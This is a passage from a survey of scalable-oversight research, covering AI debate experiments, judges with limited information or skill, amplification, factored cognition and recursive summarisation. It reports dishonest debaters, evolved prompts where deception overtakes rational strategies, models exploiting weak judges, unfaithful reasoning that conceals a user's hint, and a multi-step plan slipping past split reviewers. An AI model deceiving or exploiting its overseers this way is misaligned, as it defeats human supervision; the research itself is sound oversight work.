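Debaters also leave out evidence, usually by accident. Khan and colleagues found that the honest debater had chosen its quotes badly in 67% of the debates that ended in a wrong verdict. Often the story contained a passage that plainly settled the question, but the debater overlooked it or repeated an old quote. Michael and colleagues blamed poor use of evidence for 46% of the errors in debates between people. They expect such errors to become rarer as debaters improve, and a consultant's omissions to become harder to detect. They concede that dishonest debaters would improve too, and that the dishonest debaters in their study may have missed tactics that would have worked.

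Some answers are difficult or impossible to demonstrate with quotes. Khan and colleagues traced 26% of the errors in debates partly to this difficulty, and 14% partly to answers that the story only implies (one error could have several causes). If the answer depends on a character's gradual change of mood, for example, there may be no passage of a few dozen words that shows it.

### Training debaters to persuade

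Khan and colleagues imitated the effect of training debaters to win the judge's verdict by varying how many arguments the debater could choose from and which model wrote them. The AI judge became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive, because persuasiveness helped the honest side more. With consultants, the judge became less accurate as the consultant became more persuasive.

This result may overstate the advantage of arguing for the truth, because the debaters had never learned to lie well. Developers had already trained these models to be honest, and the models often conceded when they had to argue for a wrong answer. Kenton and colleagues found a similar but smaller effect on their hidden-text tasks.

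Radhakrishnan trained the debaters, which were versions of Claude 2. Each wrote a single argument without seeing its opponent's and was rewarded based on the judge's preference for its answer. The judge learned from the correct answers at the same time. Training used 1,586 questions, and Radhakrishnan then tested the judges on 500 others.

| Training steps | Judge with arguments | Judge without arguments |
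|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 67.2% |
| 25 | 74.7% | 66.0% |
| 50 | 77.7% | 67.0% |

A judge that saw neither the story nor a debate was right two thirds of the time, well above chance, so the arguments added only 6 points to accuracy at first and 11 at the end. Each figure in the middle column averages over all the debaters, weak and strong, so the improvement comes from what the judge learned, not from better arguments. Radhakrishnan found no strong relation between the debaters' skill and the judge's accuracy.

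Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, separated the two effects by keeping the judge fixed while the debaters trained. They had first trained the judge, GPT-4-Turbo, on people's verdicts from earlier experiments, because without this it agreed with consultants 72% of the time. The debaters were copies of Llama 3 8B, a much smaller model. The debaters first learned to imitate old transcripts, then wrote pairs of alternative speeches and were trained to favour the one that led to a better verdict.

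On 433 test questions, the judge was 4 percentage points more accurate with fully trained debaters than with debaters trained only by imitation. The researchers had given the debaters no information about which answers were correct. Training the same model to act as a consultant made it more convincing but did not make the judge more accurate.

Training also changed the debaters and consultants differently. Trained debaters used 96% more quoted words than at the start of training. Trained consultants used 70% fewer, although this change was barely significant, and almost everything they quoted in their second speech was repeated from their first. The debaters' success carried over to another judge, an untrained GPT-4o, far better than the consultants' did, probably because the consultants had learned what worked on one particular judge.

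A debater can become more persuasive without giving more evidence. In *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025), Reedi, Gaven and colleagues evolved a debater's prompts while leaving the model itself unchanged. They started with 35 short prompts in seven categories, such as rationality, flattery and deception. One prompt was to use statistics, and another was to lie. The prompts competed in tournaments where copies of the model Qwen 2.5 debated questions about a story the judge could not read. After each tournament, the researchers discarded the worse half of the prompts and had a language model write variations on the rest. As a control, they kept the worst prompts instead in one category.

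In the run that Reedi and colleagues present, rational strategies led the ranking for most of the 20 generations, but deceptive strategies overtook them in the last two. The researchers also report that strategies that won more debates produced more accurate verdicts, with a correlation of 0.89. However, this figure comes from ten questions and includes the deliberately bad prompts, which would strengthen the correlation even if the good strategies did not differ. Prompts selected for helping the judge find the truth usually lost more accuracy on new questions than prompts selected for persuasion. The researchers still advise against using persuasion as the only objective, because it can reward deception.

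### Why the first experiments came out differently

Parrish and colleagues found no benefit from arguments in either of their two experiments, but nearly every later study found that debate helped. Arnesen and colleagues report that Michael's team attributed the difference to their own debates being longer, more flexible and more interactive. In the single-turn experiment by Parrish and colleagues, each side wrote at most 500 characters, and nobody could ask a question. Sessions in the study by Michael and colleagues averaged about 1,000 words, and the judge could keep asking questions until satisfied.

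Later results make interaction a less likely explanation. Khan and colleagues found that people judged a finished transcript as accurately as a debate in which they could ask questions. Kenton and colleagues saw no significant change when they cut debates from three rounds to one. Interaction may matter more when the debaters are skilled people. In a third of the wrong verdicts after human debates, the judge had ended the debate after one round or immediately after changing sides, before the debaters could respond.

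Arnesen and colleagues looked more closely at what an opponent contributes. They compared debate with three versions of consultancy:

| What the judge reads | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant, who defends the wrong answer half the time | 68% |
| A consultant for each answer, judged separately, with the scores combined | 72% |
| A consultant for each answer, side by side | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

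Seven of the nine points between consultancy and debate come from seeing a case for each answer and comparing them directly. At most two come from anything specific to debate, such as replying to the opponent, and even those may come from a difference in training, since the debaters had trained against an opponent and the consultants had not. Judges were just as accurate on single-turn debates, in which nobody could reply, as on two-turn debates.

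Given what each study compared debate with, the early experiments disagree with the later ones less than their titles suggest. Parrish and colleagues' comparison judges already had snippets chosen by both sides. These snippets helped, but adding short arguments to them did not. Khan and colleagues got the same result when they compared quotes alone with quotes and arguments. Most other studies compared debate with a single consultant, or with no evidence at all, which leaves more room for improvement.

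The judge's access to the story matters for the same reason. People who could search the text for 90 seconds were already right about two thirds of the time, and they could check the context of a snippet themselves instead of relying on an opponent to supply it. A slightly different time limit would probably not have changed the result, because accuracy hardly varied in a pilot with limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds.

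Michael and colleagues did not test judges who saw only the quotes, so nobody knows how much the arguments of skilled human debaters added to the quotes they chose.

### A judge that can check a few facts

With verified quotes, the debaters decide what the judge can check, but an experiment published in April 2026 let the judge decide. A language model invented three continents, each with a page of politics and history, and wrote 106 questions about them. One question was whether a blockade had strengthened or weakened one state's economy compared with its rival's. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B read the page and debated each question three times, for a total of 318 debates.

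The judge read only the debate. It could then ask an oracle, another copy of the same model with access to the page, whether the text supported a particular claim. The oracle could answer "yes", "no" or "not addressed". The table shows how often the dishonest debater won when the judge was as large as the debaters and when it was much smaller.

| Questions allowed | Large judge (70B) | Small judge (8B) |
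|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | not tested |

With two questions, the large judge fell for the dishonest side in about 30 debates instead of 6.

The experimenter read the debates in which the oracle had turned a correct verdict into a wrong one and found two causes. One, present in about 60% of the large judge's cases, was that the oracle had rejected a claim by the honest debater that was true or nearly true. For example, the judge asked whether the text stated that a government had paid a penalty of iron "without dispute". The text reported the payment but did not say whether it was disputed. The oracle should have answered "not addressed", but it answered "no", and the judge lost confidence in an honest argument.

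The other cause, which accounted for about 80% of the small judge's cases, was that the judge asked about a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater. The oracle confirmed the statement, and the judge concluded that the dishonest debater had the better argument. A verified quote can lead to the same mistake, because the judge learns that a statement is accurate but still has to work out whether it supports the answer.

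The experimenter regards the first problem mainly as a flaw in the design, and a better oracle would remove much of it. The second problem should become less common as judges improve, but people also make this mistake.

The recovery with 20 questions is less certain than it looks because it rests on 39 debates. If the dishonest side's true win rate had still been 5.3%, it would have lost all 39 about 12% of the time. The low rate with no questions also calls for some caution, because a judge may have been able to spot some of the correct answers by their detail. In the published example, the correct answer contains specific figures that the wrong one lacks, and the experimenter reported no score for a judge that saw only the two answers.

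How the judge chose its questions probably mattered too. In the game of counting primes, the opponent directs the judge to the one number that decides the dispute. In this experiment, the judge picked a claim without knowing the text, and nothing had shown that the verdict should depend on it. The judge also picked the claim after the debate had ended, so the honest debater could not object that the oracle had misread the page or that the confirmed fact was irrelevant.

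## Lacking information compared with lacking skill

Hidden-story debates test a judge who lacks information, but a person supervising a far more capable AI system may mainly lack skill. The results carry over to that kind of supervision only if methods that make up for a missing text also make up for a lack of skill.

Hiding a text from the judge is an easy way to create a wide gap between the debaters and a judge who can still follow an argument. A suitable judge who lacks skill rather than information is harder to find. When Khan and colleagues ran their experiments, GPT-3.5 was too weak to judge debates usefully, and GPT-4 was so close to the best available debaters that there was hardly any gap to study.

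A quote can close an information gap on its own. In the example of the alien ship, one sentence about what the ship's masters wanted gave the judge exactly the information that was missing. A quote cannot give a judge the ability to follow a proof, though. A debater can split a difficult step into smaller ones, but the judge still has to recognise that each one is valid. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* suggests that some of the gains in hidden-passage debates come from retrieving evidence rather than better checking. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, call hidden information a poor proxy for a gap in ability, because a sophisticated lie can mislead even a judge who knows the subject.

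### What a perfect reasoner would gain from an argument

One line of reasoning is that debate should help more when the judge lacks skill than when the judge lacks information. A judge with unlimited computing power who has seen only ten clauses of a contract can work out everything that follows from them, including the best case for each side. An argument that only draws out those consequences therefore adds nothing. A judge who has the whole contract but little time could gain a lot from the same kind of argument.

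Telling a person with a pencil that 83 × 97 = 8,051 helps them decide whether 8,051 is prime, because they can check one multiplication instead of doing a long search for factors. A judge who could do any calculation instantly would learn nothing from it. The researchers who repeated the pixel experiment in 2026 concluded from this kind of reasoning that arguments may help most where the judge lacks computation rather than evidence.

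The conclusion applies only to arguments from facts the judge already has, because a debater's words can themselves be evidence. Even a perfect reasoner learns something when an accuser who has read the whole contract fails to name a flaw. The conclusion also shows only where arguments could help. The factorisation is useful because it is much easier to check than to find, and a judge gains nothing from an argument if each step is as hard to check as the original question.

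In one result that fits the prediction, Khan and colleagues' judge, who could not see the story, did better with quotes alone than with quotes and arguments. The harder test is whether arguments help a judge who can already see all the information.

### Tasks with nothing hidden

In their 2024 study, Kenton and colleagues ran debates on 128 questions from each of nine datasets. Six of the datasets hid nothing from the judge:

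- MMLU has school and college questions on many subjects.
- GPQA has very hard science questions.
- TruthfulQA has questions that tempt models to repeat common misconceptions.
- GSM8K has arithmetic word problems. The judge chose between two short programs, only one of which computed the right answer.
- PrOntoQA has logic puzzles with all the premises stated. The judge chose between a correct chain of reasoning and a copy with its statements negated.
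- MMMU has college-level questions about images.

Gemini 1.5 Pro played both debaters. The table compares each judge's accuracy after a debate with its accuracy when it answered alone, over the five datasets without images.

| Judge | Effect of debate |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | worse than answering alone |
| GPT-3.5 | better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | no significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | worse than answering alone |

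On the image questions, which only Gemini 1.5 Pro could judge, the difference was not significant either (p = 0.11). Debate did beat consultancy on the text tasks.

Kenton and colleagues consider the two middle judges the most informative. Gemma 7B was probably too weak to learn much from a debate, and Gemini 1.5 Pro was judging copies of itself, so there was no gap in ability between judge and debaters. They conclude that debate helped slightly or not at all. One p-value of 0.037 among several comparisons is weak evidence even for a small benefit.

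Kenton and colleagues read 12 PrOntoQA debates in which their strongest judge chose the wrong answer. In 11 of them, the judge made a logical error despite having all the premises. The losing debater had often correctly identified the flaw in its opponent's reasoning, but the judge couldn't use the rebuttal. The prediction about scarce reasoning leaves out this case. Of 12 wrong verdicts on TruthfulQA, by contrast, six came from ambiguous questions and only one depended on a fact that the judge would have had to look up.

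When the researchers told judges to reason step by step before giving a verdict, accuracy stayed about the same or fell. They suspect that weak judges then preferred their own reasoning to the debaters' better reasoning. They also point out that developers train models to answer questions directly but rarely to judge debates, so some of the missing skill may be specific to judging and easy to teach.

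Khan and colleagues had similar difficulties before they settled on hidden stories. They spent a few weeks trying debates in which everyone had the same information, but these did not raise judges above their unaided scores. Judges weaker than GPT-4 did not improve. When GPT-4 played every role, the transcript mostly added noise on questions GPT-4 could already answer, and on the others the debaters couldn't produce valid arguments either. The researchers did not treat a few weeks of failure as strong evidence. One of them proposed a tougher test for later, with a GPT-4 judge and GPT-5 debaters on tasks where GPT-5 was much better. If debate did not raise the judge's score in that test, that researcher would count it against debate.

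None of the debaters in these experiments had been trained to debate. In 2026, Kenton and colleagues trained a model on competition-style mathematics problems. Nothing was hidden from the judge, but it was weaker than the model and could solve 66.7% of the test problems itself. The trained model's accuracy peaked at 72.6% when the judge alone supplied the reward, 74.7% when a critic also argued against each solution, and 77.3% when rewards were based on the true answers. The critic therefore closed 45% of a 4.7-point gap. When the researchers weakened the judge further, the model learned to exploit it sooner, but letting the model reply to the critic made up for this. This result is the closest so far to the prediction, because additional argument compensated for the judge's reduced skill.

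### A judge without a calculator

Judges and debaters can also differ in the tools they have. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) gave some debaters a calculator but did not give the judge one. The judge could read the whole problem but had to do the arithmetic unaided.

They also object to measuring success by the judge's accuracy. A judge that believes whatever a model tells it will score well if the model is usually right, as current models are on easy problems, even though the judge provides no supervision. Hiding text from the judge also makes comparisons misleading. A judge reading a debate full of quotes sees more of the text than one answering alone, so debate can score better merely because it shows the judge more of the text.

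They propose measuring how much a model gains by arguing for the truth. Let p₁ be the probability the judge gives to the right answer when the model argues for it, and p₀ the probability it gives to the wrong answer when the model argues for that instead. The agent score difference is then

log p₁ − log p₀

If the judge believes the truthful model with probability 0.8 and the lying one with probability 0.6, the score is the difference between the natural logarithms of these probabilities, about 0.29. A score of zero means that lying is rewarded as much as honesty. The published score uses squared errors instead, to avoid infinite values, and equals 2(p₁ − p₀). The table gives p₁ − p₀, half of the published score.

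| Method | Advantage of arguing for the truth |
|---|---|
| Judge answers alone | 0.62 |
| Judge reads one argument | 0.61 |
| Consultancy | 0.14–0.18 |
| Debate | 0.68–0.71 |

The judge was GPT-4o mini, and the 100 questions came from GSM8K. The judge did best after a debate, giving the right answer an average probability of about 0.85, compared with about 0.81 alone. It did far worse with consultancy than with no help, and the researchers suspect that a judge who can question the consultant is easier to manipulate. These averages mix debaters with and without calculators, so they don't show how much the calculators helped. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues describe the experiment as a small demonstration of their method.

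### Does a better judge need less help?

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* gives each of many models one rating as a judge and another as a debater, calculated from wins and losses as in chess. It then plots both ratings against the model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between models' answers.

On TruthfulQA, judges' ratings rose with general ability and debaters' ratings stayed flat. The same happened on PrOntoQA, where nothing is hidden from the judge, and on QuALITY, where the judge can't read the story. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles, both sets of ratings were mostly flat. A judge's ability therefore seems to matter even in some experiments meant to test only the effect of missing information.

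The researchers consider the rising line promising because it suggests that a model specialised in oversight could cope with very persuasive debaters. But a more capable judge may do better on TruthfulQA because it already knows more of the answers, and the ratings do not correct for what each judge would have scored alone. The trend also does not make up for a large gap in ratings. The researchers estimate from the fitted lines that debate succeeds 51.7% of the time when the overseen model is 400 points ahead, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Voters would be expected to prefer a model with that lead about ten times in eleven.

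### People and weaker models as judges

In their October 2026 study, Carro and colleagues also gave their debates about unfamiliar technologies to AI judges. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, with three turns of at most 100 words each and no verified quotes. The table gives the judges' accuracy before and after the debate when the researchers did not try to plant beliefs in the AI models.

| Judge | Before | After |
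|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. Most of the AI judges' training data probably included the relevant facts, so the debates gave them little new information, whereas many of the people did not know the technologies existed. If that is right, the human result belongs with the hidden-story experiments, even though nobody deliberately withheld information from the human judges.

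Gemma's result is harder to explain by missing information. It picked the right answer 72.3% of the time before the debate, and lost that advantage afterwards. Debate may make a judge less accurate if the judge can't tell good arguments from bad ones.

A second reading is that debate works best when the gap between judge and debaters is neither very small nor very large. Claude Sonnet 4 may be too close to the debaters to benefit, and Gemma too far behind. The 2024 results for Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemma 7B show the same pattern. Carro and colleagues call this interpretation tentative because they did not vary the gap directly. People also don't fit it well, since they were presumably the furthest behind Opus 4.5 and gained the most. A single scale of ability probably can't describe both a person who lacks facts and a small model that has many facts but reasons poorly.

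### Experts who may change their minds

If weak judges can't settle a dispute between experts, the experts could try to settle it themselves. Jiang and colleagues tested this in a July 2026 study. They asked pairs of strong models very hard multiple-choice questions and kept the 620 on which exactly one of the two was right. In the debate condition, each model defended its original answer for up to five turns. In the collaborative condition, each model identified the main point they disagreed on, reconsidered its confidence, and could adopt the other's answer. The discussion stopped when they agreed.

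The judges were GPT-4o mini and Gemma 3 4B. The table averages accuracy over both judges and both pairs of experts. HLE is Humanity's Last Exam, the hardest of the three question sets.

| Questions | Judge alone | Two separate experts | Debate | Collaboration | Better expert alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 24% | 56% | 57% | 71% | 63% |
| SuperGPQA | 17% | 59% | 52% | 66% | 69% |
| HLE | 17% | 55% | 38% | 49% | 62% |
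| All | 20% | 57% | 49% | 62% | 65% |

Collaboration beat debate by 12.9 percentage points on average, and it did better in 10 of 12 combinations of judge, experts and question set. The advantage was 21.3 points for one pair of experts and 4.3 points for the other.

Judges were right 20% of the time alone and 49.2% of the time with debate. They gained from seeing the choice narrowed to two answers, and on average the arguments did not help them choose between the two. One of the two experts was always right, so a judge who tossed a coin would have scored 50%. On HLE, judges did worse with debate than a coin toss would have, and worse than when they read each expert's case separately. Debate therefore did poorly on something close to the test that one of Khan's co-authors had proposed, with a wide gap between judges and experts and nothing hidden from the judges.

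The collaborative result also provides little evidence about judging. The experts agreed on at least 96% of the questions, and in the 607 cases Jiang and colleagues counted, GPT-4o mini accepted the agreed answer 605 times, so its accuracy depended almost entirely on the experts'. Trusting the better expert in each pair would have given 65% accuracy, slightly more than collaboration, but the judge couldn't have known which expert was better.

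Jiang and colleagues assume that the experts follow instructions and reason honestly. If the experts don't, or if one talks the other into a mistake, a judge who accepts every consensus offers no protection. The method's advantage over debate disappeared with better judges. With one pair of experts, the advantage was 6.3 points for the weakest judge on each question set, while the two stronger judges did about 3 to 4 points better with debate. The stronger judges apparently learned something useful from the disagreement, which fits the idea that arguments help a judge who has just enough skill to check them.

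### Varying the two handicaps separately

None of these studies changes what the judge knows while holding the judge's skill constant, and then does the reverse on the same questions. A design that did both would have four conditions:

| | Judge sees all the material | Some material is hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Capable judge | reference condition | missing information only |
| Less capable judge | missing skill only | both handicaps |

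In each condition, the experimenter would measure how much a debate adds to the same judge's unaided accuracy.

In the nearest existing comparison, Kenton and colleagues (2024) ran debates on GPQA questions with and without giving the debaters an expert's explanation. The judge started with the same information in both versions, and only the debaters' information changed. To isolate the effect of the judge's information, an experiment would need to give the explanation to the debaters in every debate and to the judge in only half of them.

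A judge's skill is harder to vary separately from its knowledge. A smaller model also remembers fewer facts, so its results as a judge on MMLU or TruthfulQA can reflect less skill or less knowledge. Experimenters can instead keep the same model and limit how long it reasons before its verdict, or use puzzles such as PrOntoQA's, which state every premise so that background knowledge doesn't help. The questions also have to be hard enough that a less capable judge still makes many mistakes when it has all the material.

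The size of the benefit is difficult to compare across conditions. For a judge without the text, the natural upper limit is the same judge with the text. A judge without the skill has no such counterpart, and perhaps no amount of explanation could make that judge as accurate as an answer key. It may be more useful to test several methods, such as debate, two separate experts, collaboration and quotes alone, in every condition and see whether they rank in the same order. If they do, hiding the text is a good way to choose between methods even if it exaggerates how well they work. This held for one pair of methods in Kenton and colleagues' 2024 data, where debate beat consultancy whether or not they hid a text. But consultancy is so weak that almost any other method might have beaten it in both settings.

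## Splitting a question so that no one sees the whole

In a debate, one judge has a small view, and two opponents decide what goes into it. In amplification, a person splits a question among copies of a model, so that each copy sees only a small part, and then combines their answers. Christiano and colleagues call the person H and the model X. H asks a fixed maximum number of subquestions, one at a time, and can choose each one after seeing the previous reply. X then learns to give H's final answer without the subquestions.

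X begins by answering at random, so at first it gives H no useful help. Once X has learned to answer the questions H can answer alone, H can use X's answers to work out slightly harder questions, which X then learns to answer. To save H's time, a second model learns to imitate how H splits questions and combines replies, and it produces most of the training examples.

Nobody supplies correct answers, so the only standard for a good answer is the way H combines the replies. If H's team overlooks something, X learns to overlook it too.

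### One round on the story question

Suppose the story is 5,000 words long and is cut into ten passages, and the question is why the captain turns the ship around. One answer is that the fuel is running out, and the other is that the distress call was a fake.

| Who | What they see | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Person | The question and the two answers | Asks where the ship turns around |
| Helpers 1–10 | One passage each, and that subquestion | Only helper 7 finds the turn |
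| Helper 11 | Passage 7, and "What does the captain learn just before this?" | Replies that the distress call was a recording |
| Helper 12 | Passage 6, and "How much fuel is left?" | Replies that the gauge shows half a tank |
| Person | The question, the two answers and the replies | Answers that the call was a fake |
| Model in training | The whole story and the question | Learns to give the same answer |

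Nobody who helped to produce the answer read more than a tenth of the story. If passage 2 mentions that the fuel gauge is broken, the answer may be wrong, and helper 12 could not have known. The model being trained can see passage 2, but training would penalise it for taking the broken gauge into account.

The 2018 experiments used a less strict version of this scheme, in which every copy of X processed all the material and only H had a small view. H was a program rather than a person, and it split five kinds of puzzle. In one, a rule moves each of 64 items to a new place, and the task is to find where an item ends up after 40 moves. H asks where the item is after 20 moves, then where an item starting there would be after 20 more. It can do this without seeing the whole rule.

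The model X learned the puzzles almost as fast as a model trained on the correct answers. For each puzzle, it needed between 6,000 and 24,000 demonstrations of how to split a question, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. Christiano and colleagues point out that these results do not show whether people can split real questions.

### The factored cognition hypothesis

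Amplification is useful for hard questions only if many workers who each see only a small part can answer them together. The assumption that they can is often called factored cognition. *Factored Cognition*, by the non-profit research organisation Ought, illustrates it with a thought experiment. You have 15 minutes to answer a question, and you can delegate tasks to 100 fast copies of yourself, who also have 15 minutes each. If each copy can call on another 100, the team has 10,101 members and about 2,500 hours, which is more than a working year. The hypothesis is that such a team could do much of what one person could with a year to think.

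Christiano and colleagues require only that copies of the model working together do better than one. If ten copies do 10% better, the model still has something to learn from. But splitting the question has to keep helping in every round, because the model stops improving at the first level where it doesn't. Splitting might stop helping with a problem from halfway through a mathematics textbook, because a reader who has done the earlier exercises has built up concepts and habits that are hard to pass on in a short message.

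Ought first tested this approach with people in 2018. In *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, Goldhaber and Evans describe how 103 volunteer programmers worked on mathematical programming problems in ten-minute turns, each passing their notes and code to someone who had not seen the earlier work. They started 40 problems and solved four. They spent an average of 72 minutes per problem, while one of them alone would have needed 20 to 90. One problem passed through 41 people without anybody fixing a single wrong line of code.

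One participant sometimes spent the whole ten minutes reading, and made the most progress when the notes named a self-contained next step, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

The result is only weak evidence against factored cognition. The volunteers had little practice, and nobody ran a controlled comparison with people working alone. The players could also open all the notes, so they were short of time rather than information.

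Ought (2020) ran a closer test in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*. An expert read a film review and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert supported the claim with subclaims, and each subclaim with short quotes. A second expert added quotes against each step. Judges saw one step at a time. Some rated a subclaim from its quotes, and others rated the main claim assuming its subclaims were true. The method accepted a claim only if every step passed.

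| What the argument contained | Claims classified correctly |
|---|---|
| The claim alone | 55% |
| The claim and quotes | 65% |
| The claim, subclaims and quotes | 69% |

Judges who saw one step could sometimes tell that it was bad. Nine of the 25 false claims had a step that judges rated as very weak, compared with one of the 24 true claims. But the researchers chose the pass marks after seeing the data, and with another setting accuracy fell from 69% to 59%. Always answering "false" would have scored 51%. The researchers also couldn't tell whether the extra layer of subclaims helped, which is the most important thing to show about factored cognition. Ought's staff wrote the claims and chose ones that suited two-layer arguments, so a real task would probably have been harder.

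### Summaries of summaries

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) split up the task of summarising a whole novel. They cut each book into about 200 passages of a few hundred words, and a version of GPT-3 summarised each passage. The model then summarised groups of these summaries until one summary covered the book, usually after three rounds of merging.

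People trained the model by writing sample summaries and choosing the better of two. They compared each summary only with the text the model had just summarised. At every level above the lowest, that text was a set of summaries. Reading and summarising a whole book took a person more than 13 hours, over 50 times as long as one of these small tasks.

For the final test, Wu and colleagues chose 40 popular books from 2020, which the model could not have seen in training. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries, and rated the model's summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and just over 15% scored 5, but on average they were much worse than the human summaries.

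The whole-book summaries also scored lower than the summaries at any single step. A summary can be faithful to the summaries it was built from and still be a poor account of the book, and someone who hasn't read the book can't easily tell. Many of the model's summaries read like lists of events. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir never mentioned his presidency.

More training on the upper levels did not help. A model trained only on the opening passages of books and their first merged summary did about as well on whole books as one trained at every level. One possible reason is that the people had worse material to judge from at the upper levels. They agreed with each other less often when given incoherent summaries.

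### Subquestions in separate contexts

A limited view can also keep out misleading information. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) compares three ways for a model to reason in writing. In chain of thought, the model reasons step by step in one text. In the second method, it writes subquestions and answers them in one text. In the third, separate copies of the model answer the subquestions without access to the original question. For example, to decide whether the band The Shins is older than Paramore, one copy gives the date The Shins formed and another gives the date Paramore formed.

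The researchers tested whether the written reasoning was faithful, meaning that it reflected how the model reached its answer. They planted mistakes in the reasoning to see whether the answer changed. They also had the user suggest a wrong answer. The model never mentioned this in its reasoning, even when it followed the suggestion.

| Method | Correct answers | Answers changed by a planted mistake | Accuracy lost after a wrong suggestion |
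|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 86.0% | 9.6% | 21.3 points |
| Subquestions in one text | 85.6% | 28.7% | 29.1 points |
| Subquestions answered separately | 81.8% | 33.6% | 9.2 points |

Separate contexts lowered accuracy by about four points, but they made the final answer depend more on the reasoning that a supervisor could read and less on the user's hint. The last column is the more convincing evidence that the small view itself helped. Using subquestions without separating their contexts made the model more suggestible, but a copy asked only when Paramore formed never sees the hint. The low-bandwidth overseer takes this protection further by receiving only very short messages.

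Some of the lost accuracy came from badly written subquestions. The model sometimes generated a subquestion that made no sense without the original question, got no useful answer, and repeated it. The study covered 1,200 questions and one model from 2023, so the size of the trade-off may have changed.

### Splitting in current AI systems

AI agents now divide up work in much the same way, usually without a person doing the splitting. In *SearchSwarm* (2026), a main agent gives research tasks to copies of the same model. Each copy sees only its instructions and sends back a short report. *Subagents vs Agent Skills* (2026) explains that splitting is appealing because models reason less well over long inputs, and splitting shortens the longest text any one copy has to handle. The main agent then has to repeat relevant information to each copy, because the copies can't see the main agent's context.

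*Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) reports that untrained models made poor use of the option to delegate parts of a long document, and did better when they read all of it. Reinforcement learning on a modest budget didn't find good ways to split the work, so the researchers first had to train the model on examples.

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, found that a weaker model working on pieces of a very long text could beat GPT-4o reading all of it at once. Splitting lost its advantage when the answer depended heavily on links between the pieces. These studies measure how well the systems perform, not whether a supervisor could divide the work in the same way to catch a system's mistakes.

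### Properties that no part shows

If clause 12 of a contract requires payment within 30 days and clause 840 requires it within 60, a helper who reads either clause alone finds nothing wrong. With 1,000 clauses, comparing every pair takes 499,500 checks, and comparing every group of three takes about 166 million. It would take far less work for each helper to list any deadlines and for another helper to compare the lists, but somebody has to think of looking for deadlines first.

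A plan spread over many steps can escape notice for the same reason. One change to a program might write customer records to a log file, and a later change might send log files to an outside company. If a different reviewer sees each change, both reviewers could reasonably approve the one they see.

Sometimes the evidence is so scattered that no short extract contains it. One false claim in Ought's film experiment was that a film featured high-school activists. The supporting quotes called the activists "kids" and "brats". Remarks throughout the review showed that they were adults, but the opposing expert couldn't fit these into a 200-character quote.

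Xu and colleagues separate this problem from ordinary mistakes by splitting the final score into three factors:

share of the best score kept = task × combiner × workers

The first factor is the share of the best score that the system would keep if the workers and the combiner both did as well as the format allows. The other two account for what the real combiner and workers lose. If the factors are 0.6, 0.95 and 0.95, the system keeps 54% of the best score, and better models could raise this only to 60%. To exceed 60%, the designer has to change what the workers report.

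Their example is finding the second-smallest number in a long list. Suppose one helper has 2, 7 and 8, and another has 3, 6 and 9. If each reports only its second-smallest number, the person sees 7 and 6 and can't recover the right answer, 3. Each helper needs to report its two smallest numbers, so that the person sees 2, 7, 3 and 6 and can pick out the 3.

The median is harder, because the medians of the parts don't determine the median of the whole. But if the list contains only whole numbers below 1,024, the person can ask every helper how many of its numbers are below 512, then keep halving the range. This finds the median in ten rounds, and nobody sees the whole list. So a property that no part shows may still be easy to find with the right subquestions, though nobody knows what those would be for the theme of a novel.

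### Facts lost on the way up

A helper has to decide what to report before anyone knows what will matter. In a mystery novel, a detail from chapter 2 may not matter until the last chapter, after the summary of chapter 2 has left it out. Hints of growing resentment between two characters may each be too small to include in a chapter summary, even if the resentment is what the book is about.

Wu and colleagues measured something close to this with 100 questions about books and films. The ordinary final summaries contained a correct answer to 10 of them. When the researchers gave the model the question at every step, so that it could keep the relevant details, the number rose to 29. But the model then has to go through the whole book again for each question.

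Another remedy is to keep pointers from each summary to its source, so that a reader who doubts a statement can trace it through the levels to the original passage. Ou and Lapata (2025), in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, added source passages back when merging summaries, because merging can amplify statements the model made up. This improved summaries of legal documents and stories. Wu and colleagues wanted to let their judges consult the book, but their models could not take in enough text at once.

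Pointers work better for catching false statements than omissions, because no pointer leads to a fact that the reply leaves out. In the story about the captain, a person who checks the reply about fuel is led back to passage 6, where the gauge does show half a tank. To discover that the gauge is broken, the person would have to ask all ten helpers whether anything in their passages casts doubt on the reading.

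### Errors that add up

If a task has 100 independent steps, each 99% reliable, the chance that all succeed is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. With 1,000 steps it is about 0.004%. This matters most when any single error would make the final answer wrong, but a conclusion drawn from a large majority of studies can still hold despite a few mistakes.

Requiring every step to pass also makes it easy to reject good arguments. At the setting that gave 69% accuracy, Ought's method accepted only one of the 25 false claims, but it rejected 14 of the 24 true ones.

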